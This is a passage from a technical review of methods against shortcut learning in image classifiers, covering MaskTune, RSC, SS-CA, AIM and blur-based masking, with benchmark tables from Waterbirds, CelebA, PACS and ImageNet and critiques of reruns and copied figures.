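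The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99% of the training pictures of 0–4 and 1% of those of 5–9. Of the two test sets, the ordinary one had no squares, and the biased one reversed the training pattern, with a square on every 5–9 and none on any 0–4.

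As a control, they masked a randomly placed window with a side of up to half the picture's width. The accuracies were:

| Test set | Random masking | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0% | 98.5% |
| Biased | 59.1% | 98.3% |

Guidance made a large difference here, unlike in Fong and Vedaldi's ImageNet comparison. The shortcut sits in a corner, which random windows rarely cover, and it is small enough for a guided mask to remove completely. The mask can also hide it without hiding any of the digit, because the two don't touch, whereas most shortcuts in photographs are harder to separate from the core evidence.

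The result shows that the classifier learned to read the digits, but not whether it can still use the square, because neither test set contains squares without digits.

In an appendix, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added two coloured patches as two separate shortcuts and repeated the masking for up to three rounds. One version added each new mask to the earlier ones. The other applied only the newest mask to the original pictures. The accuracies, in %, were:

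| Rounds | Masks added up: biased / ordinary | Newest mask only: biased / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 / 59.9 | 28.1 / 64.4 |
| 2 | 97.0 / 98.6 | 30.7 / 62.1 |
| 3 | 98.9 / 99.0 | 24.9 / 58.8 |

One round of masking improved little on ordinary training, which already reached 18.6% on the biased set, probably because the classifier switched from the first patch to the second. Combining the masks from all rounds hid both patches and left only the digit. Using only the newest mask uncovered the first patch again, so the classifier could return to it. The same thing happens in the two-cue calculation when the program discards the pictures from earlier rounds.

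Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping the masking when the classifier can no longer fit the masked pictures. Wei and colleagues' segmentation experiments suggest that this can be too late. If there is only one shortcut, a second round would also do harm, because it would hide the digit. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran one round in their other experiments to save time. UrbanCars, a later benchmark, tests several shortcuts in more realistic pictures.

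### Hair colour and birds

CelebA and Waterbirds are the standard tests of worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the worst group is usually blond men. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of the CUB collection and pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut because about 95% of training pictures show a bird on its usual background.

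Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found two kinds of error in Waterbirds. Some backgrounds already contained a bird, possibly of the other type, and some landbirds had the label "waterbird" because their species had similar names. They removed or corrected these pictures by hand and ran their experiments on the corrected set. On both tests they used a ResNet-50 (accuracies in %):

| Test | ERM, worst group / average | MaskTune, worst group / average |
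|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 78.0 / 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, corrected | 80.8 / 94.0 | 86.4 / 93.0 |

The gain on CelebA is large. The best of the other methods that used no group labels at all reached 55.0%. Group labels make a big difference even when used only to choose a method's settings. Just Train Twice, which retrains a classifier with more weight on the pictures it first got wrong, reached 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them.

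MaskTune also lowered the average accuracy on CelebA by 4.3 points. Gender predicts hair colour for most of these portraits, so a classifier that relies on it less will make more mistakes on them. Average accuracy would fall whether the classifier dropped gender completely or just gave it less weight, so we can't tell from these two figures which happened.

On Waterbirds, correcting the data raised worst-group accuracy more than masking did. ERM scored 60% in an earlier paper and 80.8% on the corrected set, although differences in training may explain part of the gap. MaskTune added another 5.6 points, reaching 86.4%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, reached 89.3% on the corrected set. The standard deviations were 3.1 points for Group DRO and 1.9 for MaskTune, so it is uncertain whether having labels helped in this comparison.

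### Objects on other backgrounds

ImageNet-9, the test set from Xiao and colleagues' work on backgrounds, comes closer to testing for a second cue because it includes objects with no background. The accuracies, in %, were:

| Pictures | Baseline | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Background from another picture of the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Background from a random class | 75.6 | 78.6 |
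| Object only | 85.6 | 88.1 |

MaskTune improved accuracy on objects shown without a background by 2.5 points. The classifier still used the background, though. Replacing a background of the right class with one from a random class reduced accuracy by 12.5 points for MaskTune and 14.2 points for the baseline. These results are the paper's best evidence that MaskTune strengthened one cue without removing another. But the gains are small, the baseline figures come from Xiao and colleagues instead of a matched training run, and the comparison lacks a test on backgrounds alone.

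Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also applied MaskTune to the full ImageNet, with no particular shortcut in mind. Accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. They expect that if a model trained with ERM first relies on, say, a cow's head, masking the head will make it learn skin texture as a second cue. As support, they cite classes that improved greatly, such as "projectile, missile" (25% to 80%) and "crane" (44% to 82%). Since overall accuracy fell, however, other classes must have lost more than these gained. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so some of the first gain may come from predictions shifting between two nearly identical labels.

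### What the propositions prove

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give two theoretical results. Proposition 1 assumes that training always returns the least complex model that fits the training data perfectly. If the models before and after masking both fit the data, then

C(final model) ≥ C(initial model)

where C measures complexity. The proof takes one step. The first round of training could have chosen the final model but chose the initial one, so the final model can't be simpler.

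They say this result shows that masking leads to a more complex model that discovers new features, but it proves less than that. The inequality also holds if the two models are identical, as they may be when the mask is too small to matter. Greater complexity also doesn't imply more cues. In the two-cue example, with the squared norm as the measure of complexity, plain training gives 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1, while the swapped classifier (0, 1) has a complexity of 1, which is ten times as high, and uses only one cue. A model that memorises the masked pictures can be more complex still. The assumption also doesn't describe the actual procedure well, because one epoch at a small learning rate doesn't search for the least complex model.

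Proposition 2 concerns linear models with more features than training examples. The initial model uses a feature s and other features z, and the final model uses only z. Both have the smallest norm that fits the training data. Let β be the minimum-norm weights that predict s from z in the training data. The two models give a new example the same score if and only if

s = β·z

that is, if the hidden feature still has the relationship to the others that it had in training. The proof also yields the size of the disagreement:

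final score − initial score = w_s (β·z − s)

where w_s is the initial model's weight on s. In the two-cue example, s is the meadow, z is the muzzle, β = 3 and w_s = 0.3. For a cow on sand, s = −3 and z = 1, so the disagreement is 0.3 × (3 + 3) = 1.8. This matches the scores calculated earlier, −0.8 for plain training and 1 for the swapped classifier.

The final model in Proposition 2 doesn't use s at all, so by construction it has completely swapped one cue for another. The proposition therefore supports keeping the initial model and comparing it with the final one.

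### Keeping the old model

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do this in selective classification, where a classifier may withhold a prediction. For each class, they multiply the initial model's probability by the fine-tuned model's. The pair predicts a class only if this product exceeds a threshold γ. They set γ on validation pictures so that the pair makes predictions for a chosen share of them, called the coverage.

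Suppose the initial model uses only the background and the fine-tuned model uses only the animal. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the class that its cue indicates, and 0.5 to both classes if its cue is missing:

| Picture | Initial model, "cow" | Fine-tuned model, "cow" | Product for "cow" | Product for "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a meadow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Cow on a blank background | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
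| Cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With γ = 0.2, the pair outputs "cow" for the first two pictures, so it does not need the background, and it abstains on the third, where the two cues conflict.

The pair keeps both cues even if fine-tuning made the second model stop using the first cue completely. A single fine-tuned model has to learn the new cue without losing the old one, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. For two-class logistic models, multiplying the probabilities has the same effect as adding the scores. The sum of the weights (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 1) is (0.3, 1.1), so the strong cue contributes 0.9 and the weak one 1.1. Combining the pair this way resembles Sutton and colleagues' combined models, but every picture has to pass through two networks.

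The error rates on answered pictures, in %, were as follows. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and one-sided prediction is an earlier method for selective classification:

| Pictures and target coverage | One network's confidence | One-sided prediction | MaskTune pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 9.58 | 9.74 | 8.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 6.52 | 4.67 | 4.74 |
| SVHN, 100% | 3.86 | 4.27 | 3.68 |
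| SVHN, 90% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Cats and dogs, 100% | 5.72 | 5.93 | 4.83 |
| Cats and dogs, 90% | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.94 |

The pair did best at full coverage, where it has to classify every picture, but at 90% coverage one-sided prediction was slightly better on two of the three collections. Combining any two networks usually reduces errors, because they make somewhat different mistakes. The paper doesn't compare the pair with two ordinary networks, or with a pair whose second network had trained on random masks, so it doesn't show that the masks contributed.

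### When the classifier already looks at the bird

MaskTune removes a shortcut only if the classifier uses it more than any other cue. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by comparing average XGrad-CAM scores in different parts of the training pictures. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained by ERM gave higher scores to the bird than to the background. The difference was greatest for the pictures with the lowest loss.

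They found the opposite on Dominoes, which pairs vehicles with handwritten digits, much like Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures. The vehicle determines the label and the digit agrees with it 90% of the time, but the classifier attended more to the digit. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues conclude that ERM favours whichever part, core cue or shortcut, makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset.

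Their own method first separates the region that the classifier uses from the rest of the picture. It hides pixels from the lowest score to the highest and finds the point where the loss rises sharply. The pixels still visible at that point form the important region. The method then pastes this region from one picture onto the rest of a picture from another class, fills any gaps with the average colour, and retrains only the last layer on these combinations and the original pictures.

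A combination needs a label, so the method has to know whether the important region is the object or the shortcut. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues trained a classifier under each assumption and compared the worst-group accuracies on validation pictures with group labels. MetaShift, the fourth test, consists of cats and dogs that appear with different furniture and other objects:

| Test | Important region treated as the object | Important region treated as the shortcut |
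|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |

Methods that made the wrong assumption failed badly on three of the four tests. MaskTune always hides the important region, so on Waterbirds its masks would mostly cover the birds. Fine-tuning would then teach the network to predict the type of bird from the water or land behind it. The same thing happened in the two-cue example with the labels exchanged.

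The choice hardly mattered on CelebA. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain this by noting that the classifier's map doesn't cover all of the hair, so some hair remains in both regions. This may also help explain why MaskTune succeeds on CelebA, since some hair would usually stay visible whatever the mask covered.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a related test on trained models, without retraining them. Masking the regions with evidence for the intended task lowered performance on every dataset, while masking shortcut regions often preserved or improved it. With a fine grid, random masks also sometimes severely lowered performance, so part of the drop may occur because masked images look unfamiliar to the model.

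If MaskTune's masks mostly cover the bird, mask size may explain its 5.6-point gain on the corrected Waterbirds set. A mask that covers only the highest-scoring cells may hide the bird's head and leave its body, so that fine-tuning teaches the model a second core cue. A larger mask would hide the whole bird and leave only the background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues didn't report worst-group accuracy for different mask sizes on Waterbirds, but a later rerun varied the size.

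### Reruns and repeated figures

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, adapted MaskTune's official code and compared it with ERM on several tasks. They assumed that nobody has group labels, even for choosing settings, so they picked the masking cut-off with the best average accuracy on validation pictures. They used a small convolutional network for digits and a ResNet-18 for photographs. The worst-group accuracies, in %, were:

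| Task | Shortcut | ERM | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | one of two colours | 56.0 | 72.8 |
| Which of ten digits | one of ten colours | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Waterbirds | background | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| CelebA, 15% of the training pictures | gender | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| Six human actions | typical scene | 29.6 | 17.6 |

The last row gives the accuracy on the worst class, because that collection has no group labels. MaskTune did better than ERM on two tasks and worse on three. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the failures on the ten-digit and action tasks to masks that removed relevant features. In the digit tasks, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask can't hide the colour without hiding part of the digit. MaskTune still improved accuracy on the odd-or-even task, where the chosen cut-off was high and the masks were small.

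The Waterbirds result supports the explanation based on mask size. The cut-off with the best validation accuracy was the mean, which gives the largest masks of all the settings tried. The resulting classifier had higher average accuracy than ERM (98.2% versus 97.7%) but lower worst-group accuracy. Both differences would follow if the masks hid the birds and the network learned more about the backgrounds, which match the label in most pictures.

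Smaller masks did better. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the best cut-off had about 1.5 times the worst-group accuracy of the chosen one, which puts it near 54%, well above ERM. But someone without group labels can't tell which cut-off is best. With the ten digits, even the best cut-off reached only about 27%, so better selection wouldn't have been enough. They also found that MaskTune lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 70.1% on the original CUB pictures, which have no known shortcut. That loss is much larger than the one on ImageNet.

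Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found another failure on Dominoes, where MaskTune reduced worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%. This is surprising, because Dominoes is the test where their own analysis found that the classifier mostly used the shortcut, and they don't explain it. The masks may have covered only part of the digit, or parts of both the digit and the vehicle. On CelebA, MaskTune reached 79.4% in their experiments, close to the original result, but they used class-balanced data. Only about 15% of CelebA portraits show blond people, so balancing the classes makes the classifier more likely to answer "blond", which can raise accuracy on blond men whatever cue it uses.

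Their Waterbirds comparison is misleading. They list MaskTune at 86.4% and ERM at 70.8%, an apparent gain of 15.6 points. They mark the MaskTune figure as their own reproduction, but it matches the 2022 result exactly, including the standard deviation. The 2022 result comes from the corrected set, where ERM reached 80.8%.

More recent comparisons in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), *DDB* (2025) and *SAGE* (2026) repeat the same MaskTune results of 86.4% on Waterbirds, 78.0% on CelebA and 66.3% on MetaShift, with identical standard deviations. These tables therefore appear to copy earlier results and provide no new evidence about the method.

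In an independent study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that validation sets with very few pictures from the minority groups made choosing settings unreliable for the methods they tested, which didn't include MaskTune. Collecting group labels might therefore not be enough to find a good cut-off for MaskTune on Waterbirds. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of the training set, or 56 pictures, and a smaller validation set with the same proportions would contain even fewer.

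## Choosing the target by gradient or by search: RSC and SS-CA

If an attribution map marks the wrong region, a guided mask hides something the classifier didn't need and leaves the cue it relied on visible. A map is called faithful if the regions it marks determine the output. Two methods try to choose the target differently. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) mutes features inside the network instead of pixels, and Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA) searches for the target by removing regions and observing the effect.

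### How a map can miss the evidence

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over the grid can erase the evidence from the map. Take a network with one feature map and two grid cells, whose later layers compute the "cow" score as

S = A(1) − A(2)

The gradient is +1 at the first cell and −1 at the second, so the average is zero and the map is blank, although both cells affect the score. This can happen in networks like VGG-16, whose later layers treat each position differently.

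Gradients also fail on a classifier that uses several independent cues, which is what guided erasure is supposed to produce. Suppose the muzzle m and the hide h each have strength 1, and the score is S = min(1, m + h), so that either cue is enough. Changing either strength slightly leaves S at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing one cue entirely also leaves S at 1, and the score drops only when both are removed.

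A more direct test of faithfulness uses two altered pictures. The deletion test hides the marked region and checks whether the score falls. The insertion test shows only the marked region and checks whether the score stays high. In the example with the muzzle and the hide, the muzzle passes the insertion test but fails the deletion test, which shows that the picture contains another sufficient cue. In either test, the score may also fall just because the partly hidden picture looks unfamiliar.

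*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces SS-CA, cites earlier findings that gradient-based maps are only weakly faithful and that some fail sanity checks or change when the picture changes slightly. The paper's own evidence is indirect. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, training with Grad-CAM masks lowered accuracy from 73.31% to 72.78%, while training with masks from a search-based method raised it to 73.65%. Better masks would explain this, but the differences are small.

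### RSC: muting the features with the largest gradients

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, designed RSC for pictures in a style that the network hasn't seen in training. It works on the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet-18 produces 512 feature maps on a grid of 7 by 7 cells:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every value in this layer.
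2. Average the gradients over the feature maps to get one number per cell, or over the cells to get one number per feature map.
3. Set the third of the cells (or feature maps) with the largest averages to zero.
4. Compute the loss from the remaining features under the original label, and update the whole network.

Each step thus mutes about 16 of the 49 cells or 171 of the 512 feature maps. The program chooses between the two at random and mutes features for only a third of the pictures in each batch.

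The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes. In the two-cue classifier, the gradients are simply the weights. Plain training gives the strong cue a weight of 0.3 and the weak cue 0.1, so RSC mutes the strong cue and the update raises only the weak cue's weight. Once the weak cue has the larger weight, RSC mutes it instead. If RSC is applied to every picture, the two weights stay roughly equal, and the strong cue still contributes three times as much as the weak one. That ratio was nine to one with plain training and one to one when the largest contribution was deleted. It could differ in a real network, because training also changes the strength of the features.

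Huang and colleagues tested RSC mainly on PACS, which contains seven classes of objects in four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The accuracies of a ResNet-18, in %, were:

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photos | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.96 | 73.93 | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| Cutout | 79.63 | 75.35 | 71.56 | 95.87 | 80.60 |
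| Muting random features | 79.55 | 75.56 | 74.39 | 95.36 | 81.22 |
| Muting the strongest activations | 81.03 | 77.86 | 76.65 | 96.11 | 82.91 |
| RSC | 83.43 | 80.31 | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |

RSC beat random muting by 3.9 points, so guidance appears to matter here. The gain was largest on sketches, which have no colour, so the network may have learned to rely more on shape. In a version that muted only cells, muting a third of them gave the best accuracy (83.95%), compared with 82.84% for about a seventh and 81.97% for two thirds. RSC also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.13% to 77.18%.

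However, two choices by Huang and colleagues favour RSC. They set the share to mute by comparing accuracies on the styles that were supposed to be unseen, and they took the figures for standard training from an earlier paper.

In their theoretical analysis, a smaller gap between the loss with muted features and the loss with intact ones gives a tighter bound on the error in new styles, and each small update narrows the gap if muting raises the loss. But the analysis treats the features as fixed and measures the gap on training pictures, so memorising the muted pictures would also close it. In practice, the update changes the whole network, which could also encode the same cue in more cells or feature maps, so that muting a third of them would no longer remove it.

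### The DomainBed retest

The advantage disappeared when RSC and ERM ran under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test system called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) and used it to compare fourteen training methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and each unseen test set, and repeated the whole study three times.

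*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists results from DomainBed's official repository for six of the collections (accuracies in %):

| Collection | What changes between training and test | ERM | RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how colour relates to the label | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.6 |
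| VLCS | source of the photographs | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| PACS | style | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Office-Home | style | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Terra Incognita | location of the camera trap | 46.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | | 70.9 | 70.6 |

On PACS, Huang and colleagues reported 87.83% accuracy for RSC with a ResNet-50 and 83.29% for standard training (ERM). In the retest, careful tuning raised ERM's accuracy by about 2.2 points, and RSC scored about 2.6 points lower than in the original paper. A weak baseline therefore explains only about half of the original gap. Choosing settings on the test styles may explain part of the rest, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM gained 2.3 points on average when they selected its settings with data from the test set.

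None of the fourteen methods beat ERM by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements were statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that this doesn't refute the earlier work, because stronger implementations might still improve on ERM. They note that most of the methods can behave like ERM under some settings. RSC does when it mutes almost nothing, so a tie with ERM may be partly due to mild muting being selected in the search.

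Terra Incognita is the collection closest to the cow-and-meadow problem, because each camera has its own background. RSC leads ERM there by 0.5 points, with standard errors of 1.0 for RSC and 1.8 for ERM, so the retest gives no sign that muting made the network less dependent on the background. Even the original gains on sketches could have come from the network replacing colour with shape as its cue.

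### SS-CA: searching for regions that change the decision

SS-CA works on pixels and tests regions by removing them. Chen and colleagues start from LIMA, a method that explains a prediction by selecting a small set of regions. Their version, Counterfactual LIMA, looks for regions whose removal would make the classifier prefer a particular wrong class. For a picture of a goose, the procedure is:

1. Choose a rival class at random from the highest-scoring wrong classes, for example "coot".
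2. Divide the picture into regions, and start with an empty set S.
3. Add the region that most increases the sum of the two values below. Repeat until the prediction changes or the search reaches its limit, which is 20 steps in the best configuration.
4. Fill the selected regions, and check whether the resulting picture is suitable for training.
5. Train on the original and filled pictures together, with the label "goose" for both.

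The search adds up a deletion value and an insertion value:

deletion = λ₁ · P(coot | picture without S) + λ₂ · [1 − P(goose | picture without S)]

insertion = λ₁ · [1 − P(coot | S alone)] + λ₂ · P(goose | S alone)

P is the classifier's probability for a class, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the parts. A high total means that S alone looks like a goose and the picture without S looks more like a coot.

The fill is a weighted mixture of three versions of the region. The version with only the picture's low frequencies has a weight of one half, and a blurred copy and the mean colour have a quarter each. Chen and colleagues avoid black patches, noise and other pictures because these can distort the picture's meaning. A filled picture is suitable if the lead of "goose" over the best other class has shrunk but the classifier still predicts "goose".

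This last condition helps prevent over-erasing, but it also removes some of the most useful pictures. If a classifier recognises the goose only by its head, hiding the head completely makes it misclassify the goose as a coot, and SS-CA discards the picture. SS-CA keeps pictures where the fill leaves enough of the head visible or where the classifier can already use something else, such as the wings or the pond. It should therefore be better at strengthening a second cue that the classifier can already use than at teaching it a new one.

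### Results and cost of SS-CA

Chen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and TinyImageNet. Besides ordinary test pictures, they used ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and cartoon versions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch. They compared SS-CA with standard training and with two earlier methods guided by maps like Grad-CAM. Those two methods never changed an accuracy on these collections by more than 0.7 points, whereas SS-CA often made a large difference (standard training → SS-CA, in %):

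| Training data and network | Ordinary test pictures | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 71.44 → 77.14 | 31.63 → 49.67 | 33.94 → 38.02 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 79.01 → 81.49 | 37.05 → 40.76 | 25.07 → 26.74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 79.01 → 78.93 | 36.79 → 38.42 | 25.72 → 26.78 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-101 | 75.67 → 80.27 | 11.29 → 20.81 | 11.34 → 22.67 |

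Chen and colleagues froze CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. In this experiment, SS-CA could therefore change how much weight the classifier gave each existing feature, but it couldn't create new feature detectors.

An ablation with CLIP on ImageNet separates the choice of region from the fill (accuracies in %):

| Training | Ordinary test pictures | ImageNet-R |
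|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.44 | 31.63 |
| Grad-CAM masks | 71.57 | 31.72 |
| Counterfactual Grad-CAM masks | 71.80 | 32.18 |
| LIMA masks | 71.78 | 32.03 |
| Counterfactual LIMA masks | 72.35 | 34.77 |
| Counterfactual LIMA masks with the mixed fill | 77.14 | 49.67 |

The search beat the gradient maps, but it accounts for only 3.1 of the 18 points gained on ImageNet-R. Adding the mixed fill accounts for the other 14.9. Chen and colleagues don't test the mixed fill on randomly chosen regions, so the search may not be necessary for most of the gain. The gain also needs an independent check, because it is large given that the filled pictures have a weight of only 0.03 in the loss, compared with 1 for the originals.

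SS-CA takes 1.54 times as long as standard training and uses 1.37 times as much memory. Training with Grad-CAM masks takes 1.25 times as long and training with LIMA masks 1.79 times. Chen and colleagues limit this overhead by running the search only at intervals and capping the number of filled pictures in each batch.

They motivate the method with the example of a swan, which a classifier should recognise by its head, neck or wings, whichever is visible. None of their accuracy comparisons tests recognition with some parts hidden. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the whole object, and the tests with noise, blur and changed contrast also leave all its parts in view.

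The search could be used for the missing test. If the classifier recognises S alone and also recognises the picture without S, the picture contains two sufficient cues. Counting such pictures before and after training would show whether SS-CA increased their number. The test would also need to check that the second cue is on the object, not the pond.

### AIM: learning which features to keep

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, take the opposite approach to RSC and train the network to select which features to keep. Small additional networks take the feature maps from several stages as input and output a mask of zeros and ones for each. The classifier receives only the features where the mask is 1, in training and at test time. The ordinary classification loss also trains these additional networks, so they need only class labels.

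For pictures with strong shortcuts, a further loss limits the masks' area:

(r − τ)²

Here r is the share of cells the mask keeps, and τ is the target. Training starts with τ = 1, which keeps everything, and gradually lowers it to 0.35 or 0.25.

Alshami and colleagues expect that a network that must select a few regions will select those that generalise best, which they take to be the genuine features of the object. They report that their method was more accurate than the underlying networks on Waterbirds and on another bird dataset with misleading backgrounds. Its attribution maps were also more concentrated on the object.

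But a shortcut that always holds in training predicts the labels as well as the bird. In the two-cue example, a classifier limited to one cue would keep the strong one, whether that is the animal or the meadow. AIM's success on birds therefore depends on the bird being the easier cue to select, or on exceptions to the shortcut in the training set. AIM also pushes the network to use less evidence, so even when it removes a shortcut, it does not encourage learning a second core cue.

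### Can muting late features remove a cue?

RSC and AIM both mask features after the network has processed the whole picture. By then, information about the meadow may have reached the cells over the cow, because each layer combines information from neighbouring positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far this information spreads.

They run a trained classifier on two versions of a picture, one with a cue and one without it. At a chosen layer, they take the features at the cue's original location from the second run and insert them into the first. The rest of the network then computes a new score. Their measure of withdrawability is

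W = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

Suppose the "cow" score is 10 with the meadow and 4 without it. If the replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5, W is 5/6, so replacing activations at the meadow's original location can still remove most of its influence. If the replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 9, W is 1/6.

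They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs' features that lies at the cue's original location. When W falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers, they call this evidence lock-in. The results for the background in Waterbirds and for the shortcuts in UrbanCars, a collection of cars with misleading surroundings, were:

| Pictures and network | Locality fell before W | Stable lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
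|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

Lock-in usually began around three fifths of the way through the network, well before the last convolutional layer, where RSC mutes features. Muting only the cells over the meadow in that last layer would often leave most of the meadow's influence in place. Masking the meadow's pixels avoids this problem because the cue never enters the network.

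RSC may still work despite this result. It mutes the cells with the largest gradients wherever they are, and in some steps it mutes whole feature maps, which could remove a cue that has spread across the grid. This may be why muting feature maps as well as cells raised RSC's accuracy on PACS from 84.17% to 85.15%. Wang and Lu also measured finished classifiers, whereas RSC is applied during training, so measuring W in a network trained with RSC would be a more direct test.

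Lock-in may also make attribution maps misleading. In a ResNet-50, the score is the average of the class activation map, so at the last convolutional layer W is the share of the meadow's effect that appears over the meadow in the map. If W is near zero, most of the effect appears elsewhere, mainly over the cow. A guided mask would then hide the cow, although part of the evidence marked there came from the grass. This could have contributed to Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' finding that a classifier's maps favoured the bird on Waterbirds, but nobody has tested this.

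For the vision transformer, some loss of withdrawability is unavoidable. Wang and Lu never replace a global token such as CLS, so if the classifier bases its decision on that token, changing the patches after the last layer can't affect the answer. The informative result is therefore how early withdrawability falls. The method also requires someone to specify the cue and provide a matching picture without it. It shows only that the cue's original location no longer controls the answer, so a different intervention might still remove the cue at a later layer.

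Wang and Lu use these measurements in a correction called Evidence Reset. The classifier stays frozen, while a small added network chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces the features at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Averaged over the two networks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. Removing the background from the picture instead gave 85.7%. This suggests the original classifier could already recognise most of the birds but gave the background too much weight. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the added network also trained on the class labels and may have supplied some of the missing information.

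## Blur, grey or inpainting: what the fill leaves behind

Masking hides a cue from the network only if the fill removes it. A black patch removes everything under it, but adds a colour and an edge that weren't in the picture. A blurred copy looks more natural because it keeps part of the original, and that part may still identify the class.

### What a Gaussian blur removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

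r(x)(p) = Σ_q G(p − q) · x(q), with G(d) proportional to exp(−‖d‖² / 2σ²)

Here p and q are pixel positions, the weights G add up to one, and σ sets how far the averaging reaches. Fine patterns average out and coarse ones survive. Stripes that repeat every L pixels keep this share of their contrast:

exp(−2π²σ² / L²)

After a blur with σ = 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, those that repeat every 40 pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. A zebra with narrow stripes therefore becomes a grey shape with four legs, in the same place and in front of the same yellow grass. A coloured square 10 pixels wide keeps 15% of its contrast at the centre, but one 40 pixels wide keeps 91%.

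Guided blurring can therefore suppress fur, feathers, eyes and lettering, but not the green of a wide meadow, the blue of the sea or the rough outline of a large animal. If the classifier recognises cows by green colour and the attribution map marks the grass, blurring the grass hardly changes that colour. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture, so a blur that removes only texture may also leave the main cue on the object intact.

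### Blurring as partial erasure

Leaving some of the cue can be an advantage. Suppose a blur leaves a fraction b of the strong cue in the two-cue classifier, so that the altered pictures are (3by, y). Training then requires 3b·w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are

w = (3b, 1) / (1 + 9b²)

The intact pictures meet the requirement automatically, because they contain more of the strong cue. On an intact picture the two cues contribute:

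| Share of the strong cue left, b | Strong cue's contribution | Weak cue's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no blur) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 (complete erasure) | 0 | 1 |

Complete erasure causes a cue swap, but a blur that leaves a ninth of the strong cue makes both cues contribute equally, even when no pictures hide the weak cue. The right amount of blur depends on the relative strength of the cues, which nobody knows for a photograph, and the same σ leaves different fractions of a small cue and a large one. A real network could also learn separate detectors for sharp and blurred grass, which the linear model can't do.

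Blurring also lowers the risk of over-erasing. If a picture contains only the strong cue, black paint leaves nothing that identifies the label, while a blur with b = 0.1 leaves a faint trace. The classifier learns more from that trace when more pictures share it. With the accidental detail from the earlier example (r = 10), the minimum-norm classifier gets 47% of the required score from the trace with a thousand such pictures, but less than 1% with ten, and gets the rest by memorising.

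### Birds filled in four ways

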